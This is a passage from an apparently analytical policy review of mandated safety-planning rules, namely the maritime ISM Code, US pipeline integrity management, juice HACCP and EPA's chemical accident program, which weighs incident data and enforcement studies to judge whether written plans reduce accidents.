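The IMO panel obtained audit results for 2019 to 2023 from six classification societies and one flag state. One society found breaches of the Code in about 9% of its audits, another in 45% to 50%, and most of the rest in 20% to 30%. The fivefold gap suggests that the societies apply different standards, though their clients may also differ in quality.

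Interviewees from nearly every part of the industry told the panel that classification societies risk a conflict of interest, because the shipowner pays them and can switch to another society. Some societies had also helped develop the systems they later audited. One company described ships and offices that passed an audit with no findings, then received 20 findings from a port inspector or an oil company within weeks. Half of the groups still considered certification effective.

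In the Asia-Pacific region, the number of port inspections that found breaches of the Code fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023, out of roughly 30,000 a year. But inspectors detained a larger share of the ships with such breaches, 38% in 2023 compared with 25% in 2013. Either the remaining breaches were more serious, or inspectors had stopped recording the minor ones.

The way inspectors record breaches may have changed. In 2013 they listed 3,100 breaches in those 2,329 inspections, so some inspections found more than one. In 2023 the number of breaches exactly equalled the number of inspections with a breach, which would be an odd coincidence unless inspectors had begun to enter one breach per ship. That change alone would not reduce the number of inspections with a breach, but it makes the whole series harder to trust.

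Records of working hours are a clearer sign that some ships comply only on paper. In a study the panel cites, port inspectors found that at least 90% of ships complied with the rules on work and rest. In a survey of 4,860 seafarers, the rate was 12% to 16%. The inspectors were largely checking records that crews had filled in themselves.

### Forms that crews fill in afterwards

Between 2006 and 2009, Bhattacharya studied how crews used the system by interviewing 20 managers and 67 seafarers at two tanker companies and spending 49 days on four of their ships. Both companies had good reputations, valid certificates and far fewer detentions than average.

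The managers thought their systems were sound and blamed accidents on crews who did not follow them. The seafarers said they relied on experience and the procedures were too general to help when something went wrong. On one ship the engineers worked from their own manual, which dated from before the company managed the ship. It had diagrams of the pipes and notes on past hazards.

On all four voyages, officers spent several hours a week on forms and checklists. They filled in some long after the task and falsified others. One officer completed the planning forms for a passage the ship had already made. The company's auditors mainly checked documents, so a false entry could satisfy them.

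Fear also made the reporting system unreliable. Most seafarers worked on short contracts and worried that they wouldn't get another if they reported a mistake. A chief officer said they reported only injuries or damage to the ship or jetty. The Code expects companies to learn from near misses, but they can't do so if crews don't report them to shore.

Two companies are a small sample, but they were better run than most, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to them. The 2024 survey for IMO supports this. Of the 273 seafarers who answered a question about how to improve the Code, 27.5% complained of too much paperwork, and 14 described falsifying records to hide long hours. One mentioned a 29-page form for familiarising new crew with a ship. The question invited complaints, so these figures do not measure how common the problems are.

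Bhattacharya's evidence is not enough to show that the Code is a failure, as he claims. The four ships had safety records at least as good as their companies' averages, and he could not observe how they would have operated without the Code. The Code may also work by changing what managers ashore do. Most groups the panel interviewed thought it had raised safety standards, and many credited it with making those managers responsible for what happens on board. That responsibility might lead a company to buy better equipment even if its crews ignore the manual.

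### Revising the guidelines

In June 2025 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to revise its guidelines on how governments and companies should apply the Code. IMO's *MSC 110th session* cites gaps in how they apply it now and says the work will run until 2028. The expert panel had recommended involving seafarers in writing procedures, tailoring them to each ship, and overseeing classification societies more closely. It had also proposed changes to the Code itself, including a way for seafarers to report breaches to the authorities.

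Work on the guidelines began at a meeting on 20–24 July 2026, according to *IMO III 12* (2026), a summary by DNV, a classification society that itself certifies ships. Delegates set up a group to continue the work between meetings and agreed a timetable for draft amendments. They also reviewed 59 recent accident investigations, in which poorly implemented safety management systems were again a recurring problem.

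## Pipeline incidents under US integrity management rules

Since the early 2000s, US pipeline operators have had to write and follow "integrity management" plans for the stretches of line where a failure could do the most harm. On gas pipelines, corrosion and faulty pipe or welds cause few incidents in those stretches, but there is no evidence that incidents there have become rarer overall. Even a clear drop in incidents would be weak evidence that planning alone works, because the same rules also require operators to inspect their pipe and repair it by set deadlines.

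### What operators have to do

The rules followed a series of accidents in the 1990s. *Testimony of the Pipeline Safety Trust* (Caram, 2025) describes one in 1999, when a pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, spilled nearly 250,000 gallons of gasoline into a stream. The gasoline caught fire and killed three boys. Bill Caram directs the Trust, a watchdog group set up with money from the legal settlement.

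The first rule, in the Research and Special Programs Administration's *Pipeline Safety* (2000), covered operators with at least 500 miles of pipeline carrying hazardous liquids, such as crude oil and gasoline. A similar rule for gas transmission lines, the high-pressure pipes that carry gas over long distances, took effect in February 2004. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) now enforces both rules, and state agencies inspect most lines that stay within one state.

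The most detailed assessment of the gas rule is NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015). NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Under the gas rule, an operator has to:

1. **Find the high consequence areas.** For each point on the line, the operator works out how far the heat from a burning rupture would reach. The pipe is covered if that circle contains enough homes, or a place such as a school or a busy playground.
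2. **List the threats.** There are nine categories, including corrosion, manufacturing defects, equipment failure and damage by other people's digging.
3. **Rank the pipe by risk.** The operator chooses or builds its own risk model.
4. **Inspect.** Operators had to inspect half of the covered pipe by December 2007, starting with the riskiest, and the rest by December 2012. They must reinspect it at least every seven years.
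5. **Repair.** The deadline depends on how serious the defect is.
6. **Deal with other threats.** Inspection cannot find some threats, such as operating mistakes, so the operator chooses other measures, such as training or automatic shut-off valves.

The rule for liquid pipelines also protects environmentally sensitive areas. It has generally required reinspection every five years and allowed 60 or 180 days for non-urgent repairs.

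For most inspections, operators send a sensor called a "smart pig" through the pipe to look for dents, cracks and thinning metal. They can also fill the pipe with water at high pressure to see whether it holds, or use "direct assessment", which means digging up selected spots to look for corrosion.

The rules therefore combine a planning mandate with fixed standards. The operator decides which threats apply and which inspection method suits them, but it must inspect the pipe and address serious defects. PHMSA's *Overview* lists both inspecting pipe and improving operators' management among the rules' objectives. If corrosion failures fall, an order to inspect every seven years might have achieved the same result without a plan.

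### Incidents before and after the gas rule

The table adds up the NTSB's yearly figures for all gas transmission lines on land. A "significant" incident is one that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or costs at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars.

| Period | Significant incidents | Deaths | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 156 | 3 | 43 |
| 1999–2003 | 225 | 21 | 41 |
| 2004–2008 | 269 | 5 | 22 |
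| 2009–2013 | 296 | 10 | 82 |

The average rate rose from 13 significant incidents a year per 100,000 miles of pipeline in the decade before the rule to 19 in the decade after it. NTSB concludes that the rate climbed until 2004 and then levelled off, although incidents kept rising more slowly after that. Changing prices may also have pushed more incidents over the cost threshold for significant incidents.

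These totals are a poor test of the rule because only about 7% of gas transmission pipe is in high consequence areas. About 11% of significant incidents between 2010 and 2013 happened there, so preventing all of them would have reduced the national total by only about a tenth. Deaths are an even weaker test because one explosion, in San Bruno, California, caused eight of the 15 deaths in the decade after the rule.

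Caram told Congress in July 2025 that significant incidents on all types of pipeline had fallen too little over 20 years, and that progress on reducing deaths had stalled for the last ten years. On liquid pipelines, accidents affecting people or the environment had declined very slightly since 2010, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The oil industry's account is more favourable. The *2025 API LEPA Pipeline Performance Report*, by two trade associations, finds that incidents on liquid pipelines fell by 22% between 2021 and 2025. Both accounts use PHMSA's data, but the industry's covers a much shorter period and counts all reported incidents. It is also hard to credit the liquid rule with a fall that began 20 years later, unless operators had only recently learned to use the rule well.

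### Pipe inside and outside high consequence areas

Comparing covered pipe with uncovered pipe is more informative than a national trend, because the same economy and much the same technology affect both. The table gives incidents per 100,000 miles per year, calculated from NTSB's counts for 2010 to 2013, with the counts in brackets.

| Cause | Inside high consequence areas | Outside |
|---|---|---|
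| Corrosion | 3.7 (3) | 4.3 (48) |
| Faulty pipe or weld | 2.5 (2) | 4.2 (47) |
| Equipment failure | 15.0 (12) | 8.2 (92) |
| Excavation damage | 10.0 (8) | 4.7 (52) |
| All other causes | 21.2 (17) | 8.4 (94) |
| Total | 52.5 (42) | 29.8 (333) |

NTSB concludes that the rule has kept corrosion and material failures low in high consequence areas, citing their share of incidents, which was 12% there and 28% elsewhere. But that share also depends on how common other incidents are. Per mile, the gap is much narrower. At the rate found elsewhere, pipe in high consequence areas would have had about seven such failures instead of five, a difference that chance could easily explain.

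The effect may also be larger than the rates suggest, because operators must report an incident if it causes enough property damage, which is more likely near buildings. Incidents from causes other than corrosion and material failure were about 2.2 times as frequent inside high consequence areas as outside. If that excess came entirely from reporting, covered pipe should have had about 15 reported corrosion and material failures, so the five it had would be a reduction of two-thirds. Some of the excess is probably real, since people dig more often near towns, so the reduction is probably smaller than that.

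An older fixed standard could account for part of any reduction. Federal rules already limited the stress on gas pipe to 40% of its rated strength in the most densely populated places, compared with 72% in the countryside. Pipe with that extra margin can lose more metal before it fails, whether or not its operator has a plan.

NTSB found no evidence that the total number of incidents on covered gas pipe had declined. Incidents rose from 6 in 2010 to 12 in 2013, mainly from causes other than corrosion and faulty pipe. PHMSA changed its reporting criteria in 2011, which may explain some of the rise. PHMSA did not publish the mileage of covered pipe until 2010, so NTSB could not calculate an incident rate for the years before the rule.

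Results are better for corrosion and material defects, where the rule requires inspection and repair, than for threats such as equipment failure and operating mistakes, where it relies more on measures the operator chooses. This pattern weakens the case for planning, though the comparison may be unfair because operators have little control over some threats, such as digging by neighbours.

In the later data that Caram describes, gas pipelines have similar incident rates inside and outside high consequence areas, while liquid pipelines have significantly higher rates inside them. Corrosion incidents in these areas have declined, however. Caram says there may be reasons other than failings in the program but does not know what they are. Differences in reporting are a weaker explanation for liquids, because operators must report even small spills wherever they happen. Perhaps liquid pipelines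 have more pumps and valves per mile near cities.

### Inspections of uncovered pipe

Operators inspect a lot of pipe that the rule doesn't cover. NTSB counts 205,854 miles of gas transmission inspections from 2010 to 2013, only 19,550 of them in high consequence areas. Some pipe appears more than once in these figures. A smart pig travels from one access point to the next, so an operator that needs to check a mile of pipe beside a school may also inspect 50 miles under farmland.

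The comparison therefore understates what inspection achieves. The difference between the two groups measures only the additional effect of being covered. If operators inspected and repaired all their pipe equally well, the groups would have similar corrosion rates even if inspections had prevented hundreds of failures.

A 2012 rupture near Sissonville, West Virginia, allows a rare comparison between neighboring gas pipelines that the rules covered and one that they didn't. All three lines were connected and had coatings and electrical protection against corrosion. Two were covered because they were in high consequence areas, and the operator had run inspection tools through them, found corrosion and repaired it. The operator had not run a tool through the third line, which was not covered, or applied what it had learned from the other two. That line burst because of external corrosion, and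 the fire destroyed three houses. One accident can't show how often the duty to inspect and repair prevents failures, but this one shows how it could.

The division between the two groups is also unreliable, because operators decide which pipe belongs in each. In 2009 a gas line ruptured near Palm City, Florida, on a stretch that the operator had left out of its plan. PHMSA later found that the rule should have covered the pipe because a high school was nearby. If nobody corrects such a mistake, a failure on pipe that should have been covered counts as an incident on uncovered pipe.

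### Repairs as a measure of success

Operators also report how many defects they repair. Between 2010 and 2013 they made about 600 repairs per 1,000 miles of gas pipe inspected, or roughly 123,000 in total. Smart pigs led to 663 repairs per 1,000 miles, direct assessment to 264 and pressure tests to 35. The methods suit different kinds of pipe, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well each method finds defects.

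The repairs are good evidence that operators did more than write documents. It is much harder to estimate how many incidents they prevented, because most small defects would not have caused a failure for years, if ever. Corrosion and faulty pipe or welds caused 100 incidents over those four years. If one repair in 1,000 prevented such an incident, the repairs cut these incidents by more than half. If only one in 10,000 did, the reduction was about a tenth. Operators might also have made many of the repairs without the rule, since most of the inspected mileage was outside high consequence areas.

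PHMSA reported in 2011 that operators of liquid pipelines had finished their first round of inspections. During that round, the kinds of accidents the inspections are meant to prevent continued to happen. In *Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Operators' Integrity Management Programs Need More Rigorous PHMSA Oversight*, an audit for the Department of Transportation's inspector general, Guzzetti (2012) counted 356 significant accidents of these kinds from 2005 to 2010, or about 59 a year. Some may have been on pipe the rule did not cover.

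### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010 a gas transmission line exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70 more. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) had included the pipe in its integrity management program and had inspected it the year before.

The pipe dated from 1956 and had a badly welded seam with a visible flaw that had grown over the decades. PG&E's database had incomplete and inaccurate information about the pipe, so the company's plan did not list manufacturing defects as a threat there. The plan did list external corrosion, so PG&E chose direct assessment, which looks for corrosion and cannot detect a bad seam. PG&E also did not dig at the spot that later failed. The seam gave way when the pressure rose during poorly planned electrical maintenance.

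PG&E did more than comply on paper, because it carried out an inspection based on its plan, but the plan was wrong because it relied on incorrect records. A smart pig or a pressure test could have found the flaw, so a fixed rule requiring either one might have prevented the explosion.

PG&E could have caught the problem in other ways. The NTSB found that PG&E's risk assessment had ignored seam cracks the company already knew about, and that the company's reviews of its own program were superficial and led to no improvement. California's regulator also failed to notice that the program was inadequate.

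San Bruno was one of five incidents on covered pipe between 2010 and 2013 for which operators had to report their earlier inspections. Operators had used direct assessment in four of the five cases, and three of those four incidents had a cause other than corrosion. Operators had not used a smart pig in any of the five. The NTSB recommended that PHMSA stop operators from relying on direct assessment alone.

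### Risk models and the people who check them

NTSB interviewed staff at seven gas pipeline operators about how they ranked their pipe. Six used a relative risk model, which gives each segment a score for every threat and combines the scores. In simplified form:

risk = (w1 × L1 + w2 × L2 + ... + w9 × L9) × C

L1 to L9 are scores for how likely each of the nine threats is to cause a failure, w1 to w9 are weights for how much each threat matters, and C is a score for the harm a failure would do. Each likelihood score combines many factors, such as soil type and pipe coating, so a model may have hundreds of inputs. The result has no natural unit, so a score of 80 is worse than a score of 40 but doesn't mean twice as many expected deaths.

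Engineers set the weights largely from experience and past failures, which tends to favour familiar threats. Most of the seven operators gave high weights to external corrosion and digging and used the same weights across their whole transmission network. A segment that crosses an earthquake fault could therefore rank too low. Engineers usually checked a model by comparing its rankings with their own expectations and adjusting the weights if the two disagreed, so the check will not reveal a danger they have overlooked.

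Averaging risk across segments can also hide a dangerous stretch of pipe. One operator's high consequence areas averaged 3,551 feet long, and the segments within them averaged 47 feet. If one such segment is ten times as risky as the rest, it raises the average risk for the whole area by only about 12%. The operator used these averages to decide which areas to inspect first.

During the first round of inspections, which ran until 2010, federal inspectors found many weaknesses. In 30% of inspections, the operator had ruled out a threat without adequate justification. In 56%, it had not properly considered how threats might combine, as when corrosion attacks pipe that a digger has already dented. The NTSB could not tell how often such errors led to incidents, because PHMSA's incident form had no question about whether the operator had identified the threat beforehand. For the same reason, it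 is unknown whether some types of risk model prevent more incidents than others.

These models are hard for inspectors to judge. In 2014 there were 99 federal and 376 state pipeline inspectors, and many of the state inspectors also did other kinds of inspection. They generally worked through a 132-page protocol, which one inspector called "basically a paper audit". Several told NTSB that they lacked the expertise or authority to challenge an operator's model. NTSB concluded that inspectors needed better training to check risk assessments, and that operators' requirements for their staff were inadequate. Only two of the seven operators required the person who validated the model to know mathematics or statistics.

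The regulator's own planning had similar faults. In 2017 GAO examined the model that PHMSA uses to decide how often to inspect each operator. Officials had chosen the model's threats and weights by professional judgement without documenting the main decisions, and they had not used data to test whether the model worked. A 2012 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General had already found a growing backlog of inspections.

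### Whether enforcement reduces incidents

Two studies by the economist Sarah Stafford test whether pipelines become safer when regulators enforce the rules more strictly. Both cover pipeline safety rules in general, so they do not measure the effect of integrity management, but they are relevant to whether inspections and fines could make a planning mandate work better.

Stafford (2013), in *Will Additional Federal Enforcement Improve the Performance of Pipelines in the U.S.?*, studied 344 operators that each had at least 100 miles of pipeline. She tested whether federal enforcement in 2006–2008 predicted operators' records in 2009–2010, adjusting for their earlier records and other characteristics. Federal inspections and fines did not predict fewer incidents. Operators that had faced more PHMSA enforcement cases later had fewer injuries, less property damage and smaller spills, but slightly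 more incidents.

The size of these estimates suggests that a few extreme events influenced them. Each additional case was associated with about 510 fewer barrels of liquid lost, although the average operator lost only about 450 barrels in total. Each additional $1 million in proposed fines was associated with $78 million more in property damage. Fines are unlikely to cause that much damage. Regulators probably fine the operators most likely to have another serious accident, and Stafford's adjustments may not have fully removed that bias.

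Stafford (2017), in *Pipeline Performance and Safety in a Federal System*, compared each of 48 states with itself over time to test whether state enforcement of gas pipeline rules in one year predicted incidents in the next. Higher fines were followed by fewer incidents and less property damage. The number of days inspectors spent on pipelines made no detectable difference. Stafford concludes that operators comply when breaking the rules costs more than following them.

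Regression to the mean could produce the same result if states impose their largest fines after unusually bad years. Using the previous year's fines doesn't solve this problem. Stafford also tested four kinds of enforcement against four outcomes, and two of the 16 estimates were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. But the estimate for incidents is nearly three standard errors from zero, well beyond the 10% threshold, so the deterrent effect may well be real.

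### Changes to the rules since 2019

In 2011 Congress told PHMSA to study whether to extend integrity management beyond high consequence areas, and PHMSA finished the study in 2016 (PHMSA 2019). Operators now also have to inspect certain gas and liquid lines outside those areas, according to PHMSA's *National Pipeline Performance Measures*. The inspections may prevent failures on those lines, but they also make pipe outside high consequence areas less useful as a comparison group.

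In 2021 GAO found that PHMSA had no measures for judging whether its 2019 rule changes for liquid pipelines improved safety. Officials said this was partly because operators had years to comply with some of the changes. Caram says that changes to the gas rule were only taking full effect in 2025, and that PHMSA took more than 12 years to act on the lessons of San Bruno.

In 2025 PHMSA asked for comments on changing the repair criteria to reduce operators' costs. Caram opposes loosening them for pipe in high consequence areas. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), published that July, covers how operators should evaluate dents, cracks and metal loss and how they must respond. If PHMSA relaxes the repair criteria but leaves the planning duties unchanged, later incident data could help separate the effect of compulsory repairs from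 that of the plans.

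## Outbreaks and accidents under food safety and chemical accident planning rules

US juice processors have had to follow food safety plans since 2002, and the rule appears to have prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. Some or most of that effect may be due to the rule's fixed standard for how many germs processors must kill, rather than to the plans. Chemical plants have had to plan for accidents since the 1990s. They now report far fewer accidents than they did then, but the data can't show how much of the decline is due to planning.

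### A juice producer's plan

HACCP began in the early US space program, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended it to fruit and vegetable juice in FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001). Suppose a small company presses apples and sells the juice in bottles. Its plan might go like this:

1. **List the hazards.** Apples may carry the dangerous bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 from animal droppings, and rotten ones may contain a toxin from mould.
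2. **Choose the critical control points.** These are the steps where the company can remove a hazard. Here they are the table where workers throw out rotten apples and the pasteuriser that heats the juice.
3. **Set a limit for each.** All juice must reach 71°C for at least six seconds.
4. **Monitor the limits.** A sensor records the temperature continuously.
5. **Correct any breach.** If the temperature drops to 68°C, a valve sends the juice back to be heated again, and the company finds out why it dropped.
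6. **Check the system and keep records.** Someone tests the thermometer regularly and files the charts for inspectors.

The company writes all of this itself, but the rule sets how safe the juice has to be. Treatment must cut the most resistant germ of concern by a factor of 100,000, known as a "5-log" reduction because 100,000 is 10 to the power of 5. The company may use heat, ultraviolet light or another method that achieves this. The juice rule therefore combines a planning mandate with a performance standard.

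### Illnesses from juice

FDA proposed the rule in 1998, after several outbreaks. The best known was of *E. coli* O157:H7 in 1996. The producer pleaded guilty to breaking food safety laws and agreed to pay a $1.5 million fine, according to Buzby and Crutchfield, two economists at the US Department of Agriculture. Large companies had to comply by January 2002, small ones by January 2003 and very small ones by January 2004.

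Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used Centers for Disease Control and Prevention records of outbreaks and illnesses from 1998 to 2008. Their difference-in-differences analysis compares changes in illnesses from juice with changes in illnesses from other foods, so a general improvement in tracing outbreaks should cancel out. They estimate that the juice rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and that its benefits compare well with its costs.

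That range looks like the spread between versions of the same analysis, so the true uncertainty is probably much wider. A single large outbreak could shift the estimate, because the data cover only four years before the first deadline. An outbreak that made 400 people ill in that period would add 100 illnesses a year to the baseline, or about a fifth of the estimated effect. Regression to the mean is another concern. FDA acted because juice had recently caused several outbreaks, so illnesses might have fallen even without the rule.

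Juice was also affected by events that did not affect other foods. FDA proposed warning labels for juice along with the HACCP rule, and the 1996 outbreak and the fine gave producers their own reasons to pasteurise. If customers kept moving away from untreated juice after 2002, the estimate includes that shift in the rule's effect. But producers who started pasteurising before 2002 would have lowered the baseline and made the rule look less effective than it was.

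Even if the estimate is right, it measures the combined effect of the 5-log standard and the written plan. A company that had never pasteurised its juice could hardly meet the standard without new equipment, and a law requiring only the same reduction might have prevented most of the same illnesses. The plan probably adds something, because it requires checks, and a pasteuriser that nobody checks will eventually fail. To separate the effects of the standard and the plan, researchers would need producers that had to meet the standard without writing a plan, and there were none. The meat and poultry rule has the same problem, because it also combines plans with limits on bacteria.

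Safety plans may do little when firms have no effective way to treat the hazard, as with raw shellfish. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from a free-market research centre, argues that FDA's seafood rule failed for products people eat raw because processors have no step at which they can remove the contamination. Illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011 despite the rule. The increase is weak evidence on its own, because people may have eaten more oysters or doctors may have reported more cases. The argument is still plausible, because an oyster dealer can write a careful hazard analysis and have no good way to act on it other than cooking the oysters.

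### What chemical plants have to prepare

EPA's rule on chemical accidents, usually called the Risk Management Program, applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals. Many are outside the chemical industry, such as waterworks that use chlorine and cold-storage warehouses that use ammonia.

Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, a study by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and partners including EPA staff, describe what a plant has to do:

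- **Release scenarios.** The plant estimates how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people live within reach. It also works through at least one less extreme scenario.
- **Accident history.** It lists every accident in the past five years that caused deaths, injuries or significant damage on site, or known harm outside the fence, including evacuations.
- **Prevention program.** It runs a safety management system with training, maintenance and reviews of any change to the process.
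- **Emergency program.** It plans its response to a release and coordinates with the local fire service.

The plant sends EPA a summary, called the risk management plan, at least every five years. The duties come in three levels. A plant has few duties if its worst-case accident would not reach homes, schools or other public places and it has had no recent accident with effects off site. The most demanding level is nearly identical to OSHA's process safety rule, which has covered many of the same plants since 1992.

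In the first filings, in 1999 and 2000, half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals would have reached fewer than 1,500 people, but the average was about 40,000 and the highest was 12 million. EPA hoped that publishing such figures would lead neighbours to press plants for improvements. It later restricted access to them for fear that they would help terrorists, which weakened one of the ways the rule was supposed to work.

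### Which plants have accidents

The first filings covered 15,145 plants and 1,896 accidents. Only 7.7% of the plants had reported any accident in five years. To find out what those plants had in common, the Wharton team gave each one a hazard score:

hazard score = log2(Q1/T1) + log2(Q2/T2) + ...

Q1 is the largest amount of the first chemical that the plant holds, T1 is the threshold at which the rule starts to apply to that chemical, and so on for each further chemical. A plant with 20,000 pounds of a chemical whose threshold is 2,500 pounds holds eight times the threshold and scores 3, because 2 to the power of 3 is 8, and doubling that stock would add one point.

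Fewer than 4% of plants with a score below 5 had an accident in the five years, compared with about 40% of those that scored between 50 and 150. Accidents were also more common at plants with more employees and at those whose parent companies had more debt relative to equity. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that indebted companies concentrate on current revenue and put off spending on safety.

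These associations do not measure what the rule achieved, and they could be misleading. For example, plants covered by OSHA's process safety rule had a much higher risk of accidents than other plants, and size and hazard score explained only about half of the difference. OSHA's rule is very unlikely to cause accidents. It applies to the more dangerous processes, and the hazard score evidently does not capture all of that danger.

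EPA's own rule cannot be tested even in this rough way, because it covers every plant in the database and so leaves no comparison group. Minor and Parrett could compare juice with other foods, using records that health officials had collected in much the same way before and after the rule. The chemical data also have a poor baseline. The first filings reach back to mid-1994, well before the June 1999 deadline, but plants compiled those histories afterwards. A plant that exploded in 1996 and never reopened did not file one. OSHA's rule was in force throughout the period, and companies could read EPA's from 1996.

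Serious accidents are also too rare to give stable totals. In the first set of filings, one 1995 release in Bogalusa, Louisiana, accounted for 4,624 of the 6,057 people treated without a hospital stay.

### Plants that filed twice

The closest thing to a before-and-after test follows the 10,446 plants that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Each filing covers the previous five years.

| Reported by the same plants | First filing | Second filing | Change |
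|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1,477 | 1,160 | −21.5% |
| Accidents with reported harm | 1,139 | 894 | −21.5% |
| Deaths | 32 | 47 | +47% |
| Injuries on site | 1,667 | 1,447 | −13% |
| Property damage on site | $891 million | $825 million | −7% |

The fall in accidents is statistically significant and happened while the plants' stocks of hazardous chemicals and the industry's output were growing. Most of the decline was in accidents that injured workers. Accidents that harmed people or property off site did not become less common.

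That pattern has two possible explanations. Plants may have protected their workers better, for example by moving them into reinforced control rooms, which would do little for the neighbours. Or they may have become less willing to report minor injuries, since a worker's burned hand is easier to leave out of an accident history than an evacuation. Kleindorfer and colleagues think that changes in reporting could account for some or all of the decline. The filings provide slight evidence against this. About 23% of the accidents in each set had no reported consequences, so plants did not have to list them. If managers had become more selective about what they reported, those accidents should have fallen the most, but they fell by no more than the rest.

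Following the same plants also leaves out a possible benefit. The number of plants that filed fell from 15,145 to 12,065, largely because plants cut their stocks to below the threshold or switched to safer substances. Some water works, for instance, stopped using chlorine gas, which removed the risk of a chlorine leak. As with the toxics laws, though, a plant that keeps its stock just under the threshold is nearly as dangerous as before. Some plants that should have filed probably didn't.

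### What EPA expected

Before it issued the rule, EPA had very little data to predict the benefits. OSHA had estimated that its own process safety rule would prevent 80% of accidents within five years. EPA thought that was optimistic and assumed 50%. It then reasoned that its own rule would roughly double what plants spent on prevention, which would halve the remaining damage. EPA therefore expected the two rules together to achieve a 75% reduction, and it credited 25 percentage points of that to its own rule.

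EPA forecast that its rule would prevent 25% of the accidents that would have happened without either rule. If OSHA's rule had already prevented half of those accidents by the late 1990s, EPA's should have halved the rest, so the reported fall of 21.5% should be compared with a figure nearer to 50%. Kleindorfer and colleagues compare it with 25% and note that it is not far off, although they judge that the rule's benefits fell short of EPA's forecast overall.

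The Wharton team also roughly estimated the dollar value of the change between the two filings. Counting deaths, injuries and property damage on site, the benefit was about −$2.7 million a year, against compliance costs of about $23 million. The benefit was negative because of the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers, exactly the increase in deaths between the filings. Had nobody died there, the same calculation would have given a benefit of about $19 million a year. Because one accident changes the estimate so much, it is weak evidence for or against the rule.

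### Accident counts since 2014

Reported accidents have kept falling. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to cut back the rule, counts 147 accidents at 12,396 plants in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023. (Elsewhere it gives the same counts for only the plants at the most demanding level, so one of the labels must be wrong.) The first filings averaged about 380 accidents a year. The accident rate per plant in 2023 was roughly 70% lower than in the first filings, or a little over 60% lower if EPA's recent counts leave out accidents without consequences.

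That large improvement could mean that planning works slowly, but better equipment or less complete reporting could also explain it. The planning duties were in force the whole time, so the period includes no years without them for comparison.

By contrast, PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026) reports a rise from 83 accidents in 2021 to 131 in 2025. PEER, a group that supports public employees on environmental issues, opposes EPA's proposal. Its figures come from reports to the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The reporting duty is fairly new and followed a lawsuit by PEER and its allies, so part of the rise may come from companies learning that they have to report. Both series could be right, since they count different accidents and overlap for only three years.

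### The argument over the 2024 amendments

EPA's proposal would undo much of what the agency added in 2024. The 2024 amendments require refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse whether they could use safer technology, such as a less toxic chemical. They also require the 662 plants that EPA considered of greatest concern to adopt at least one safety measure after each analysis. The proposal would keep the analysis only for new processes and drop the requirement to adopt a measure. EPA expects the proposal as a whole to save companies about $240 million a year.

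EPA argues that most plants already prevent accidents, since accidents are falling and at least 72% of those 662 plants had none between 2019 and 2023. But the same 662 plants, about 6% of all those registered, had 35 of the 81 accidents in 2023. Their share is high partly because a recent accident is one of the things that puts a refinery or chemical manufacturer in the group.

EPA also calculates that the safer technology requirements would have to prevent about 75% of the cost of accidents at these plants to pay for themselves, and it knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half. The calculation uses the average accident cost from 2014 to 2023, about $278 million a year. That average may understate what the requirements could save, because the period did not include a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, the kind the program exists to prevent.

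New Jersey already has similar requirements. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and used this to justify repealing an earlier federal version. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The 2022 judgment is sounder, so New Jersey's accident record doesn't show whether its rules work.

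The revision was still a proposal in August 2026, according to *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Plants do not have to comply with most of the 2024 additions until May 2027. If EPA repeals them before then, there will be no accident data to judge them by.

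## Experiments on inspections, audits and checklists

No published experiment seems to have tested a planning mandate itself by randomly choosing which firms the law covers. Researchers have run experiments on some of the parts such laws rely on, mainly inspections and audits. Random workplace inspections in California cut injuries by about 9%. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors became about 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as clean after a reform stopped plants from choosing and paying them. There is less evidence that free advice works, or that surgical checklists save lives when hospitals have to use them.

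### A safety committee law in Bangladesh

The closest thing to a trial of a planning mandate took place in Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 garment workers, the government required factories with 50 or more workers to set up a safety committee of managers and workers. The committee has to assess the factory's risks every quarter and recommend improvements. The government did little to enforce the requirement, but a group of 29 clothing companies, including Walmart and Gap, promised to make their suppliers comply.

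Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, randomly chose 41 of 84 factories for immediate enforcement, while the other 43 waited until the study ended. At each chosen factory, committee members received two days of training and wrote an action plan. The companies' staff approved the plan and checked for six months that the factory was following it. A factory that kept failing to send evidence risked losing its orders from all 29 companies.

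After about five months, the committees in these factories were meeting more often and carrying out more risk assessments. An index of safety conditions was 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much results normally vary) higher than in the other factories, which Boudreau calls a small improvement. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15% to 16%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, probably because the committees made workers and managers more willing to record them. By the last visit, a few months after the close monitoring ended, the difference in safety conditions was no longer statistically significant.

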